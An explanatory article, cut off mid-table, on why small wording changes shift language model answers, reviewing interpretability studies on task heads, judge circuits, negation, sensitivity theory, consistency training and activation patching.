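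Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of Australia. One mechanism retrieves capitals and favours "Canberra". Another brings up words that often appear near "Australia" and favours "Sydney". Because the residual stream is a sum, their direct contributions to the logits add up. With invented numbers, two wordings of the question might compare like this:

| | First wording | Second wording |
|---|---|---|
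| Contribution to "Canberra" from retrieving capitals | 5 | 2 |
| Contribution to "Sydney" from association | 2 | 5 |
| Margin of "Canberra" | +3 | −3 |
| Probability of "Canberra" | 95% | 5% |

The two contributions have swapped. Each changed by only 3, but the margin fell by 6 because the weaker push for "Canberra" and the stronger push for "Sydney" both lowered it.

Because mechanisms compete, two answers with the same margin can differ in how easily they change. Contributions of 12 and 6 give a margin of 6, and so do contributions of 6 and 0. Suppose new wording weakens the first mechanism by a quarter and strengthens the second by half. The first pair becomes 9 and 9, which is a tie. The second becomes 4.5 and 0, so the leading answer still has 98.9% of the probability.

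Mechanisms in a real network also affect one another, because later components take the output of earlier ones as input. One mechanism can therefore suppress another instead of just outweighing it.

### A default refusal that familiar names suppress

Lindsey and colleagues described such a case in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answers basketball, but it declines to answer the same question about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. In their account, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default when a user asks the chatbot a question. A familiar name activates "known answer" features, which suppress that group, so the model answers.

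To test this, they switched on the "known answer" features while the model processed the question about Batkin. The model then fairly consistently claimed that he plays chess.

A simple formula shows how suppression can make a name work like a switch:

push for declining = max(0, 5 − k)

Here k is the strength of the "known answer" features, and the numbers are again invented. Suppose the push to answer is 3. With an unfamiliar name, k is 0 and the model declines by a margin of 2. With a familiar name, k might be 4, and the model answers by the same margin. Raising k above 5 makes no further difference.

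This sensitivity to names is mostly useful, because a different name should often change the reply. It causes errors when a name is familiar to the model but the model hasn't learned the fact in question. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named one he didn't write. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that his familiar name suppressed the refusal that a less familiar name would have left in place.

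### Heads whose output names the task

Wording can also affect how strongly a network represents the task itself. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared instructions, such as "The capital city of Japan is", with prompts that give examples, such as "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:". They tested both on the same 17 simple tasks, such as finding capitals, plurals and translations. When Llama 3.1 8B gave the opposites of one set of words, its accuracy varied by up to a factor of four between prompts.

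Yang and colleagues multiplied the output of each attention head by the matrix that normally turns the model's last vector into logits, to see which tokens the head's output favours most. For some heads, which they call lexical task heads, these tokens describe the task rather than give the answer. One such head in Llama favours "cities" and "towns" when asked for a capital, whether the prompt uses an instruction or examples. When the prompt asks who makes a product, the same head favours "companies".

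A head counts as one if, in at least 10% of prompts of a given style, at least one of its top ten tokens is on a list of words for the task. A head would rarely meet this requirement by chance, since ten tokens drawn at random from Llama's vocabulary of about 128,000 would include one of 20 listed words only about 0.16% of the time. However, the method can miss heads that represent a task in a form that doesn't correspond to words.

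Among prompts that the model answered correctly, instructions and examples shared an average of 73% of a task's lexical heads. To test whether the shared heads also have the same function, Yang and colleagues recorded their average output on one style of prompt, multiplied it by a chosen factor and inserted it while the model processed a bare prompt such as "Japan:". This recovered between about 10% and 90% of the model's performance, depending on the task. Outputs recorded from instructions and from examples had similar effects, but outputs from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not.

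The heads are therefore a shared part of the mechanism, but only a minor one for some tasks. Earlier researchers found another kind of task representation, called function vectors, which comes from largely different heads. Mostly separate sets of heads produce function vectors from instructions and from examples. Changing the style of a prompt can therefore change both which components represent the task and how strongly they do so.

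### Do weak task heads cause wrong answers?

Prompts that led to correct answers activated more lexical task heads than prompts that failed, and the heads' outputs were larger in magnitude. Adding examples to a prompt also tended to both strengthen the heads and raise accuracy. In 14 of the 17 tasks, accuracy rose with the number of active heads or the magnitude of their outputs. More examples also give the network more information in other ways, so this correlation doesn't show that the heads caused the improvement.

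Yang and colleagues tested this more directly by taking prompts that had failed and replacing the task heads' outputs with a strengthened version of their average output on successful prompts. This repaired "a portion" of the failures, but they give no overall percentage. As they strengthened the task heads, a second group of heads, which retrieve facts about the subject, also contributed more to the correct answer's logit. This fits a two-step process in which task heads specify what kind of fact is needed and retrieval heads then supply it.

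The experiment shows that strengthening the heads can be enough to correct an answer. It doesn't show that their weakness caused the error, because the inserted outputs could be several times stronger than those in a successful prompt and might have compensated for a fault elsewhere. Inserting the average output at its normal strength would test this more directly. Yang and colleagues also don't describe a comparison with randomly chosen heads for these repairs, so some of the corrected answers may have been near ties that any sizeable change would have flipped.

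In an experiment with computer code, the effect of heads whose output names the language Python depended on their strength. At normal strength, the model wrote JavaScript, as the prompt required. At a moderately increased strength, it switched to Python 90% of the time. In one example at six times the normal strength, it wrote the Python inside JavaScript comments, so the original language still had some influence. At ten times, it just repeated the word "Python".

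Examples that fit two tasks can strengthen the heads for the wrong task. One prompt was "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:". Apple makes Siri, but North Korea is both the maker of the Hwasong-6 missile and its country. The model answered "America" instead of "Dodge". Compared with unambiguous prompts, such prompts activated the heads for naming a company less and the heads for naming a country more.

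In another test, the model had to pick the even number from a list. Given the examples [2, 5] → 2 and [3, 4] → 4, it did so for 94% of new lists. Swapping the digits in the second example, to give [4, 3] → 4, reduced its accuracy to zero. Both examples then also fit the rule "pick the first number", and nothing in the prompt excludes that rule, so the model's answers weren't necessarily wrong.

The internal evidence for this second test is less convincing. The heads that Yang and colleagues identified for the even-number rule mostly favour words such as "pair" and "duo", which could instead describe lists of two numbers.

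### The same judgement in two formats

Sometimes new wording changes only the form of the answer requested. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 12B two sentences describing a boy jumping into a lake. The model rated their similarity 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar.

These answers can come from the same judgement. Suppose the network computes a similarity of 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1. On a scale from 1 to 5, this becomes 1 + 4 × 0.55 = 3.2, which rounds to 3. If "Yes" requires at least 0.6, the same value gives "No". Feldhus and colleagues propose this kind of division between a shared evaluation stage that computes the judgement and a separate output stage for each format.

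To look for the two stages, they used five open models and five kinds of judgement, including grammar, similarity and the sentiment of reviews. They paired prompts with opposite correct ratings, such as one with a grammatical sentence and one with an ungrammatical sentence of the same length. They then estimated how much each connection between two components affected the expected rating,

EV = Σ r · P(r)

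where r runs from 1 to 5. For most connections, the estimate is

score = (sender's output on prompt 1 − sender's output on prompt 2) · gradient at the receiver

A large score means that the sender's output differs between the prompts and that this difference affects the rating. The researchers usually kept the 200 connections with the largest scores, out of more than a million candidates in Gemma 3 12B. In 21 of the 25 combinations of model and task, restoring at most 200 connections recovered nearly all of the difference in expected rating between the two prompts.

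They repeated the search with the same texts, but asked for yes-or-no answers or similar labels. Connections that appeared in both circuits made up the evaluation stage, and the rest belonged to the output stages. Of the 17 attention heads they analysed for judging grammar in Gemma 3 12B, three were shared, nine were specific to ratings and five were specific to the yes-or-no format.

Finding a shared part in this way doesn't prove that it computes the judgement, so Feldhus and colleagues removed the shared components and measured the damage. Judgements collapsed, while four of the five models usually lost less factual knowledge than when the same number of random components were removed. The loss could still be large. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing the shared components cut accuracy on medical questions from 78% to 48%. Removing random ones cut it to 20%, about what guessing would give on questions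 with four options. The random components could also come from early layers, where damage may affect everything that follows, and this may make removing the shared components look less harmful by comparison.

Gemma 3 12B, the model in the boy-and-lake example, doesn't show the split clearly, because its components that judge text also help with factual questions. Removing the shared components lowered its accuracy on medical questions from 79% to 18%, while removing random components lowered it to 56%. Removing just the three shared heads lowered accuracy by 14 to 18 points on three sets of knowledge questions. This was also the model in which 200 connections recovered almost none of the difference in rating for review sentiment and the helpfulness of replies.

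### Can a judgement move from one format to the other?

If the evaluation stage really works the same way in both formats, its activations should be interchangeable. Feldhus and colleagues recorded them on a prompt that earned a high rating and inserted them into a prompt that normally led to "No" or another negative label. They then counted how often the answer became positive:

| Model | Grammar | Logical consistency | Similarity | Review sentiment | Helpfulness |
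|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 99% | 100% | 66% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25% | 4% | not reported | 0% | 22% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15% | 4% | 50% | 0% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 92% | 4% | 5% | 31% | 41% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 1% | 97% | 1% | 5% |

Three of the grammar figures and three of the helpfulness figures come from 26 pairs or fewer. The transfer worked broadly only in Qwen2.5-7B. In the other four models, it changed more than half of the answers in two of 19 combinations.

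Feldhus and colleagues mostly attribute the failures to the output stage. They argue that on the logical consistency task, which has three labels (entailment, neutral and contradiction), the inserted signal spreads over all three without making any of them the most probable. But the number of labels can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen2.5-7B changed its answer on that task 99% of the time, while Qwen2.5-14B changed its answer only 5% of the time on the similarity task, which has two labels.

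They acknowledge the other possibility, that the activations of the supposedly shared stage themselves depend on the format, and one of their experiments supports this. They computed the average difference between activations for good and bad examples on one task, then added twice that difference to the activations on another. The difference taken from grammar ratings raised Qwen2.5-7B's expected rating for logical consistency from 2.75 to 4.94, but the one taken from yes-or-no questions about similarity lowered its expected similarity rating from 2.86 to 2.08.

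Both directions had to pass through the output stage for ratings. That stage responded to the direction from a different task in the same format, but not to the one from the same task in a different format. The signal in the shared components therefore seems to contain information about the format as well as the judgement. The direction from yes-or-no questions also had little or no useful effect in the other four models. The largest increase was in Llama, from 3.04 to 3.47.

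Some of the inconsistency between formats comes from reporting only the most probable token. In all five models, the expected rating matched human similarity ratings more closely than the most probable rating did. In Llama, the correlation rose from 0.71 to 0.77. If a model gives "3" a probability of 45% and "4" a probability of 40%, reporting only "3" omits how close the two were.

The circuits were fairly stable when Feldhus and colleagues rewrote the instructions. They measured the overlap between circuits with Jaccard similarity, used earlier for sets of experts. Chance would give an overlap of about 5% or less. For Qwen2.5-7B, rewording the question gave an overlap of 67% to 75% with the original circuit, about the same as between circuits traced on two different halves of the data. For Gemma 3 12B, the overlap was 54% to 55%. Renaming the labels in the prompt as well, for instance from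 "Sentence" to "Input", reduced the overlap to between 42% and 56% across the two models.

This evidence covers three tasks in two models, so it doesn't settle whether circuits generally depend on the template. The same circuit can also give different answers when the wording changes. In the Canberra example, the same two mechanisms produced both answers, and a list of the important components would be identical for the two wordings.

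### What one extra word does

An edit can also bring new mechanisms into play without changing the question or the format. In *Prompt PerturbAItions*, Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026) added a single word to the end of 900 questions on science, general knowledge and school mathematics. The word was polite, random or insulting to some degree. They limited each of seven models to a one-token answer. The percentages of correct answers were:

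| Model | No extra word | Polite word | Random word | Strongly toxic word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 64.7 | 63.3 | 60.3 | 62.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.1 | 59.9 | 45.9 | 46.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 24.4 | 19.9 | 15.7 | 15.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 26.0 | 24.8 | 19.5 | 22.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 11.1 | 11.8 | 10.0 | 11.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 28.7 | 24.6 | 25.1 | 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.9 | 32.3 | 30.4 | 30.8 |

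Strongly toxic words reduced accuracy in six models by 4% to 36% of its original value. The largest relative loss was in Gemma 2 2B, whose already low score fell by 8.8 percentage points. Llama 3.2 1B's accuracy rose slightly, but the change wasn't statistically significant.

The word's presence seems to matter more than its meaning. Random words such as "banana" reduced accuracy more than strongly toxic ones in six of the seven models. In a statistical model that accounted for question length and other factors, accuracy was lower with more toxic words, but by less than half a percentage point per unit of toxicity score. Refusals don't explain the losses either, since they stayed below 2.2%.

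Accuracy also fell unevenly across the three sets of questions, which the averages don't show. With a strongly toxic word in the prompt, Gemini's accuracy fell from 82% to 50% on mathematics but only from 36% to 35% on science. Mathematics accounted for almost 90% of its total loss in accuracy across the three sets.

Requiring a one-token answer probably makes the models more sensitive to an irrelevant word. The open models solved only 1% to 19% of the mathematics problems with one-token answers, even without the extra word. When Shimgekar and colleagues let the models answer freely, the extra word had smaller effects, and most were not significant. The results are good evidence that an irrelevant word can alter an immediate next-token prediction, but they give little reason to expect the same losses in ordinary use.

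### Do the "variant" nodes explain the errors?

Shimgekar and colleagues then drew attribution graphs for three small open models to see what had changed inside them. For each question, they compared the activation of every feature, or node, across the added words. They called the quarter of nodes that varied least "core" and the quarter that varied most "variant". On the science questions, a strongly toxic word raised the average activation of variant nodes by 163% and lowered that of core nodes by 39%. The researchers suggest that added words shift computation away from stable reasoning and towards pathways that are sensitive to wording.

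The way they chose the nodes makes much of this result unavoidable. Imagine a network with only four features, whose activations are:

| Feature | No extra word | "please" | "banana" | An insult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solving the problem | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Politeness | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Bananas | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Insults | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

The last three features vary, so they would be the variant nodes. Their average activation is zero without an extra word and between 2 and 2.7 with one, while the feature that solves the problem never changes. The real graphs contain features of this kind. For one question from each set, Shimgekar and colleagues list the most active features for each added word, including features for "please", "banana" and various insults.

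The fall in the core nodes could have a similar cause. Shimgekar and colleagues rescale the activations within each graph before they compare them. If an extra word activates new features and the rescaling depends on the total, every other feature's share shrinks even if its own activation stays the same.

They compared the two groups with randomly chosen nodes. On average, activation changed by 41% in core nodes, 122% in random nodes and 202% in variant nodes. But sorting nodes by how much their activation varies would produce this order in any network. Influence on the output is a better test, because they didn't use it to choose the nodes. It changed by much closer amounts, 40%, 45% and 49% respectively, and on the general knowledge questions it changed less in the variant nodes than in the core ones.

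The changes in the graphs also don't match the changes in accuracy well. Polite words more than doubled the activation of variant nodes on the science questions, but they lowered accuracy less than random words did in most of the models. Only two of the three models with graphs, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, were among the seven tested for accuracy, and strongly toxic words didn't lower Llama's accuracy.

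A stronger test would use one set of words to choose the variant nodes and another to measure them. It would also compare added words that made an answer wrong with added words that left it correct, then suppress the variant nodes to see whether the correct answer returned. Without such a test, the graphs show only that the network represents the extra word, which it would do whether or not the word caused an error.

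### Is one mechanism usually responsible?

In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) did intervene on changed answers, but they used other edits, replacing the names in school mathematics problems or rewriting numbers, for example "$5" as "5 dollars". These edits flipped 29% to 45% of the answers, depending on the model. Rewriting numbers did more damage than changing names in all three models tested.

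For 60 of these failures in each model, the researchers restored the original activations at the affected positions, one layer at a time. This repaired 43 failures in Llama 3, three in Mistral and none in Qwen2.5. They conclude that such failures depend on a narrow part of Llama 3 but on many components in the other two models.

A result of zero is hard to explain just by the effect being spread across many components, because restoring the activations at every affected position after an early layer should nearly reproduce the original prompt's output, however many later components respond to the edit. The positions may have been misaligned, since "$5" and "5 dollars" can have different numbers of tokens.

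Han and colleagues also set the output of one MLP block at a time to zero. This corrected 29 of Qwen's 60 failures in at least one layer. One would expect this if several mechanisms compete, since removing one contribution could let the correct answer win. But they tried every layer and counted a success at any of them, so some of these corrections may be chance flips between nearly tied answers.

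## Does training make models sensitive or insensitive?

A good predictor has to respond to some small changes. Adding "not" to a question, changing 12 to 13 in a sum or renaming one variable in a line of code can change the right answer, while a stray space almost never does. A model can therefore go wrong either by changing its answer when it shouldn't or by failing to change it when it should.

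### Changes that models miss

In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked eight models questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and then "What is not the capital of Spain?". When a model had answered the original question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated version 37% to 71% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated its answer 40% of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 52%. The negated questions are odd, so a model might sometimes treat "not" as a mistake.

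Models repeated their original answer more often when they had been more confident in it, which is expected if "not" reduces that answer's lead by too little to overturn a large one. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) supports this explanation. In its tests with pairs of possible answers, negation consistently shifted the probabilities in the right direction, but often not far enough to change which answer was more likely.

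Yoon and colleagues found that, in Gemma 3 12B, negation weakens attention heads that retrieve the original answer and activates neurons that promote a particular answer, such as "Paris". If that is also the original answer, the model is especially likely to repeat it.

Models also miss changes in programming problems. Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, replaced key words in 50 problems, for instance "max" with "min", making up to ten changes in each. Of the programs the models then wrote, 46% still passed the tests for the original problems. Not all of the other 54% adapted to the change, because the models also failed 8% to 15% of the unaltered problems. Some altered prompts may also have been contradictory, since the function's name could still describe the original task. With a neutral function name, only 34% passed the original tests.

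About 85% of programs still passed after Ismailov and Asanova deleted most of each problem's text but kept its original name. They report deleting 90% of the text, but ten steps that each remove 10% of the remaining tokens would leave about 35%. The models probably recognised many of these well-known problems from the name.

### Average sensitivity

Theorists study sensitivity with functions that take a string of n bits and return a single bit. The sensitivity of a function f at a string x, written s(x, f), is the number of positions where flipping the bit changes the output. The average sensitivity is the mean over all 2ⁿ strings:

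as(f) = (1/2ⁿ) · Σ s(x, f)

Parity tells whether the number of ones is even, and majority tells whether there are more ones than zeros. With three bits, these functions and one that copies the first bit have the following sensitivities:

| Strings | Parity | Majority | First bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 and 111 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| The other six | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 3 | 1.5 | 1 |

In the string 110, flipping either 1 changes the majority, but flipping the 0 doesn't. Averaged over all 101-bit strings, the number of bits whose flip changes the output is 101 for parity, about 8 for majority and 1 for a function that returns the first bit.

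### Why parity is hard to learn

Transformers learn to compute the majority or first bit of a bit string well but struggle with parity, especially on strings longer than those in training. Researchers have constructed parameters by hand that compute parity. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) explains why training rarely finds such parameters.

When attention averages over n positions, changing one bit typically changes the result by only about 1/n. For that bit to decide the answer, the network must magnify the change, which it can do by normalising a very short vector. Suppose one bit out of 100 changes a vector by 0.01, and the network has cancelled almost everything else, so the vector's length is also about 0.01. Normalising it to length 1 multiplies the change by about 100. If slightly different parameters leave the vector with a length of 0.1,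 normalising multiplies the change by only 10, and the bit no longer decides the answer.

Hahn and Rofin proved that

C · E[B²] ≥ as(f) / √(n log n) − H/n

Here B is the magnification from normalisation, multiplied across all layers, and E[B²] is the average of its square over all strings. C depends on the size of the parameters, and H is the number of attention heads. The right side grows roughly as √n for parity, so longer strings require larger parameters or more magnification, but it doesn't grow for majority or the first bit.

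They then measured how fragile a solution is by its sharpness, the average squared change in the output after a tiny random change to the parameters. With outputs of +1 and −1, the sharpness of a wide network that computes parity approaches at least about 1 as strings get very long, however tiny the parameter change. A network that output 0 for every string, halfway between the two answers, would have an average squared error of 1. The parity solutions therefore lie in very narrow valleys of the loss, which training is unlikely to reach.

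Experiments on strings of 4 to 30 bits agreed with this. Sharpness rose steadily with string length for parity, while for majority and the first bit it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose. Hahn and Rofin also trained networks on part of the 1,024 strings of ten bits, labelled by random functions. On the remaining strings, the networks behaved like functions that were less sensitive than the ones used to label the data.

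Writing out intermediate steps removes the difficulty. If a network writes the running parity after each bit, every step depends only on the previous result and the next bit. When networks did this, sharpness stayed low even at about 300 bits.

The proofs concern very long strings and networks in which, unlike in chatbots, every position can attend to every other. They also describe the shape of the loss but not the path training takes through it.

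### Random parameters and very long inputs

Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, studied networks before training. They proved that a network with random parameters almost surely has at least

N^((D − 1)/(2L) − 5)

strings with a sensitivity of zero once the string length N is large enough, where D is the number of entries in each vector and L is the number of layers. Parity has no such strings, so random parameters almost never compute it at all lengths. The result reflects a real bias of transformers, because a function picked at random from all possible ones has only about a 63% chance of having even one such string.

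The theorem also rules out copying the first bit, since flipping that bit always changes the output. Yet transformers learn this function reliably at moderate lengths, including in Kövér and colleagues' own experiments. The researchers explain that the theorem may apply only to inputs longer than those used in practice.

For a network with 4,096 entries and 32 layers, the formula gives about N⁵⁹, where N is the length of the string in bits. At 100 bits this is 10¹¹⁸, far more than the roughly 10³⁰ strings of that length. N⁵⁹ exceeds the number of possible strings until N reaches about 535, so the theorem can't apply to such a network below that length, and the real threshold may be much higher.

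Training doesn't pick parameters at random, so a proof about random parameters doesn't establish what networks can learn through training. However, Kövér and colleagues found that trained networks kept a bias towards low sensitivity and failed to learn parity.

### Why prompts can still be sensitive

A function with low average sensitivity can still be very sensitive at particular inputs. Take the majority of 101 bits. If 80 of the bits are ones, no single flip changes the output, but if 51 are ones, flipping any of those 51 does. About 16% of inputs are this close to the boundary, and they account for all of the function's average sensitivity of about 8.

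Complaints about prompt sensitivity usually concern prompts near a boundary, either a near tie or the edge of a stable region. The theory doesn't predict how often people write such prompts, because it weights all strings equally and covers only which functions a network can learn as strings get longer. A network can also be insensitive to most changes and still shift abruptly at a boundary, as Janiak and colleagues saw when stable regions sharpened during training. The theory doesn't explain why models ignore "not" either, since none of its proofs concern ordinary text.

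*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* gives evidence that sensitivity depends on the particular prompt. It tested models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and calculated

interaction fraction = 1 − (spread between templates over the whole dataset) / (average spread on a single question)

Suppose the model gets one question right only with template A and another only with template B. Both templates score 50%, so the spread over the dataset is zero and the fraction is 100%. The measured fraction averaged 54%, so comparing only the best and worst templates for a whole dataset hid over half of the variation on single questions. Answers that flip irregularly when the top choices are nearly tied would have this effect, even if no template suited any kind of question better.

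### Limiting the gain during training

In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) tried to build a limit on sensitivity into the network. They capped the norms of the weight matrices after every training step and removed normalisation. They also replaced the sum h + f(h) with the weighted average (1 − 1/L)·h + (1/L)·f(h), so that a block with a gain of 1 can't increase a difference between inputs. They used the capped norms to calculate an upper bound on the gain of the whole network.

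For models with 145 million parameters trained on internet text, the results included:

| Upper bound on the gain | Next token correct | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21.2% | 0.7 billion |
| 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 0.7 billion |
| 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 2.8 billion |
| None (ordinary model) | 39.4% | 0.7 billion |

A low bound therefore reduced accuracy by almost half, and the model that matched the ordinary one's accuracy had a bound too high to guarantee anything. Like other worst-case bounds, that one is probably very loose. The model's largest activation on a test batch was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model, which suggests that it runs far from the worst case. But small activations don't show how large the real gain is, so it remains unclear how much accuracy a model would lose if its gain were truly low.

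Even a bound of 10 wouldn't guarantee a stable answer when a word changes. Newhouse and colleagues limited the typical size of an embedding's entries to 1, so replacing one token could change them by up to 2. The bound would then allow the logits to change by about 20, more than enough to reverse a confident prediction.

The method worked better on smaller problems. A 2-million-parameter model trained on Shakespeare reached 60% accuracy with a bound below 2. In a small image classifier, lowering the bound from 7,619 to 15 left accuracy at about 45% and made the classifier harder to fool with deliberately chosen changes.

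### Does a larger model help?

Larger models usually cope better with rewording, but not always. Romanou and colleagues compared several sizes of the same model families. The accuracy lost under the worst variant, in percentage points, was:

| Model | Word-level edits | Padding | Average of four kinds of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
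| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 11.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.7 |

Losses from word-level edits fell steadily but only slightly as model size increased. The effect of padding was much less regular. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning lost an average of 5.1 points, more than Qwen3-4B, although a less accurate model has fewer right answers to lose. *RoParQ* (2025) likewise found that consistency across paraphrases typically rises with size but remains imperfect.

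*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* cites an older result in which the spread between prompts rose slightly from the 7-billion to the 70-billion version of Llama 2. In its own tests, models with 8 billion parameters varied less than half as much on individual questions as those with about 1 billion. But training updated all the parameters of the small models and only small added matrices in the large ones, so size may not explain the whole difference.

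The evidence on negation has changed. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which larger models were no more sensitive to negation than smaller ones, or even less so, unless they had instruction tuning (training on example requests and replies). In Yoon and colleagues' tests of instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models, the share of answers that changed when "not" was added rose from 39% at 4 billion parameters to 47% at 12 billion and 63% at 27 billion.

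### Instruction tuning and the effects of word combinations

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, compared 50 open models. They split the score of the correct answer into effects of single words and of combinations of words. In the basic version, the joint effect of words A and B is

I(AB) = v(A and B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(neither)

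where v is the log-odds of the correct answer when only those words are visible and the others are masked. They then measured how much the larger effects changed between templates that differed in details such as letter case.

Almost all instruction-tuned models were more stable than their base versions, and larger models were more stable than smaller ones. Adding one worked example to the prompt also made models much more stable. Mixture-of-experts models were less stable than dense ones, even with similar numbers of active parameters, perhaps because different templates activate different experts. The same patterns appeared with paraphrases. The improvements were mainly in the effects of single words and small combinations of words, while the effects of large combinations remained unstable.

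On a scale from 0 to 2, even the most stable model scored 1.27, the score a single effect would get if it shrank to 22% of its original size. A high score doesn't necessarily mean the model's answer changed. In the examined examples where the answer stayed the same, 60% to 80% of the larger effects were still unstable. Masking words also creates unnatural prompts, so some of the instability may not occur in normal use.

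### Training for consistency

Consistency training directly rewards a model for treating related prompts alike. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes its general form as reducing the distance between a model's outputs or internal representations for such prompts, without needing to know the correct answer. This alone isn't enough, since a model that always answers "yes" is perfectly consistent. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) therefore adds a second term for accuracy:

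loss = consistency loss + λ · accuracy loss

*Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025) trains a model towards its own majority answer instead of known correct answers. If seven out of ten wordings of a prompt lead to A, training pushes all ten towards A. Across 11 datasets, this raised agreement between wordings by 11.6% and F1, a measure of accuracy, by 8.9%. An earlier method, which pulled the model's outputs for all the wordings towards their average, slightly lowered agreement. When the model was trained on one dataset and tested on another, agreement rose in 64 of 80 combinations. The method can make a model consistently wrong, because the majority answer may be an error.

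In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, by contrast, the benefits of a consistency loss didn't carry over to new tasks. The two studies used different losses and scored answers differently, which may explain the disagreement. Hejabi and colleagues compared the likelihoods of fixed options, whereas the thesis mainly compared the words of a generated answer with those of the correct one. That method may count a harmless change of phrasing as an error, the kind of problem Hua and colleagues found with rigid scoring.

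The thesis also found that training on different wordings of the same example changes parameters in different directions. In a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, 57% of the parameters were raised by at least one wording and lowered by another. With three random sets of adjustments, the figure would be 75%. One remedy is to average only the adjustments that go in the majority direction. If three wordings would change a parameter by +3, +2 and −1, the ordinary average is 1.3, but averaging only the two increases gives 2.5.

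This roughly halved the variation between wordings in the two small models, though it lowered accuracy in one of them. It gave no clear advantage in the larger models. Some of the improvement came from consistently wrong answers. For example, one small model gave the same wrong answer under every template.

A consistency loss does not train a model to respond to "not". Yoon and colleagues instead trained models to change their preferences after a negation, and required a larger change when the model was more confident in its original answer. This reduced repeated answers and did less damage to the models' general abilities than standard fine-tuning.

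## How well can interpretability methods explain one particular shift?

A full explanation of a shift would identify the components that carried it and predict which other edits would have the same effect. It would also need support from an intervention. If a component carried the shift, restoring its output from the original prompt should bring back at least part of the original prediction.

In the earlier invented example, new wording lowered the margin of "Canberra" over "Sydney" from +3 to −3. Suppose the two prompts were "The capital of Australia is" and "Australia's capital is". To find the cause, a researcher runs the second prompt and restores one component's output at the final "is" to its value from the first prompt. The share of the shift that this recovers is

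share = (margin after patching − margin with second wording) / (margin with first wording − margin with second wording)

With invented numbers, the results might be:

| Restored output | Margin of "Canberra" | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.0 | 0% |
| Head A, which retrieves capitals | −0.6 | 40% |
| MLP B, which promotes associated words | −1.2 | 30% |
| Head C, which tracks punctuation | −2.7 | 5% |
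| A and B together | +2.4 | 90% |

Restoring A or B alone leaves "Sydney" ahead, but restoring both puts "Canberra" ahead again. Together they recover 90%, more than the 70% sum of their separate shares, so the effect of restoring one depends on whether the other is also restored.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes such combinations as logic gates. An AND gate needs both inputs, an OR gate needs only one, and an ADDER sums them. Restoring one input of an AND gate recovers nothing, so a researcher who patches components one at a time would miss both. The reverse experiment, inserting outputs from the second prompt into the first run, would find them because disturbing either input breaks the gate. An OR gate behaves the opposite way. The paper therefore recommends patching in both directions.

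Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, use a similar ratio, called faithfulness, to judge a whole circuit. They let the circuit respond to the new prompt, hold the rest of the model at its values from the old prompt, and divide the resulting change in output by the full model's change. A value of 1 means the circuit reproduces the whole change.

Such ratios become unreliable when the original change is small. If a margin only went from 0.1 to −0.1, a component that moves it by 1 gets a share of 500%. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, a circuit with 31 connections had a faithfulness within 0.27 of the ideal value, but a larger circuit missed it by about 80. They found that these extreme values usually came from dividing by a number close to zero and didn't mean that the circuit lacked something important. For a near tie, the change in margin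 is therefore more informative than the share.

### Estimating the effect of a patch

Patching components one at a time takes a separate run for each, which is slow when a model has hundreds of thousands of neurons. Gradient attribution estimates all the effects at once by multiplying the change in each component's activation between the two prompts by the slope of the margin with respect to that activation in one of the two runs. Feldhus and colleagues scored connections in a similar way.

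This estimate can fail completely when a shift crosses a steep boundary, such as the edge of a stable region. Suppose the margin stays at −3 until an activation reaches 1, rises to +3 as the activation goes from 1 to 2, and then stays there. If the activation is 0 with one wording and 8 with the other, the slope is zero at both values. Gradient attribution then gives the component a score of zero, although it caused the entire change of 6.

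Two other methods look at the path in between. Both move the input from one prompt's embeddings to the other's in small steps. Integrated gradients averages the slope over all the steps and multiplies it by the total change in the activation. Conductance multiplies the slope in each step by the activation's change in that step, then adds up the products. In the example, four steps might look like this:

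| Step | Activation | Change in activation | Slope of the margin | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
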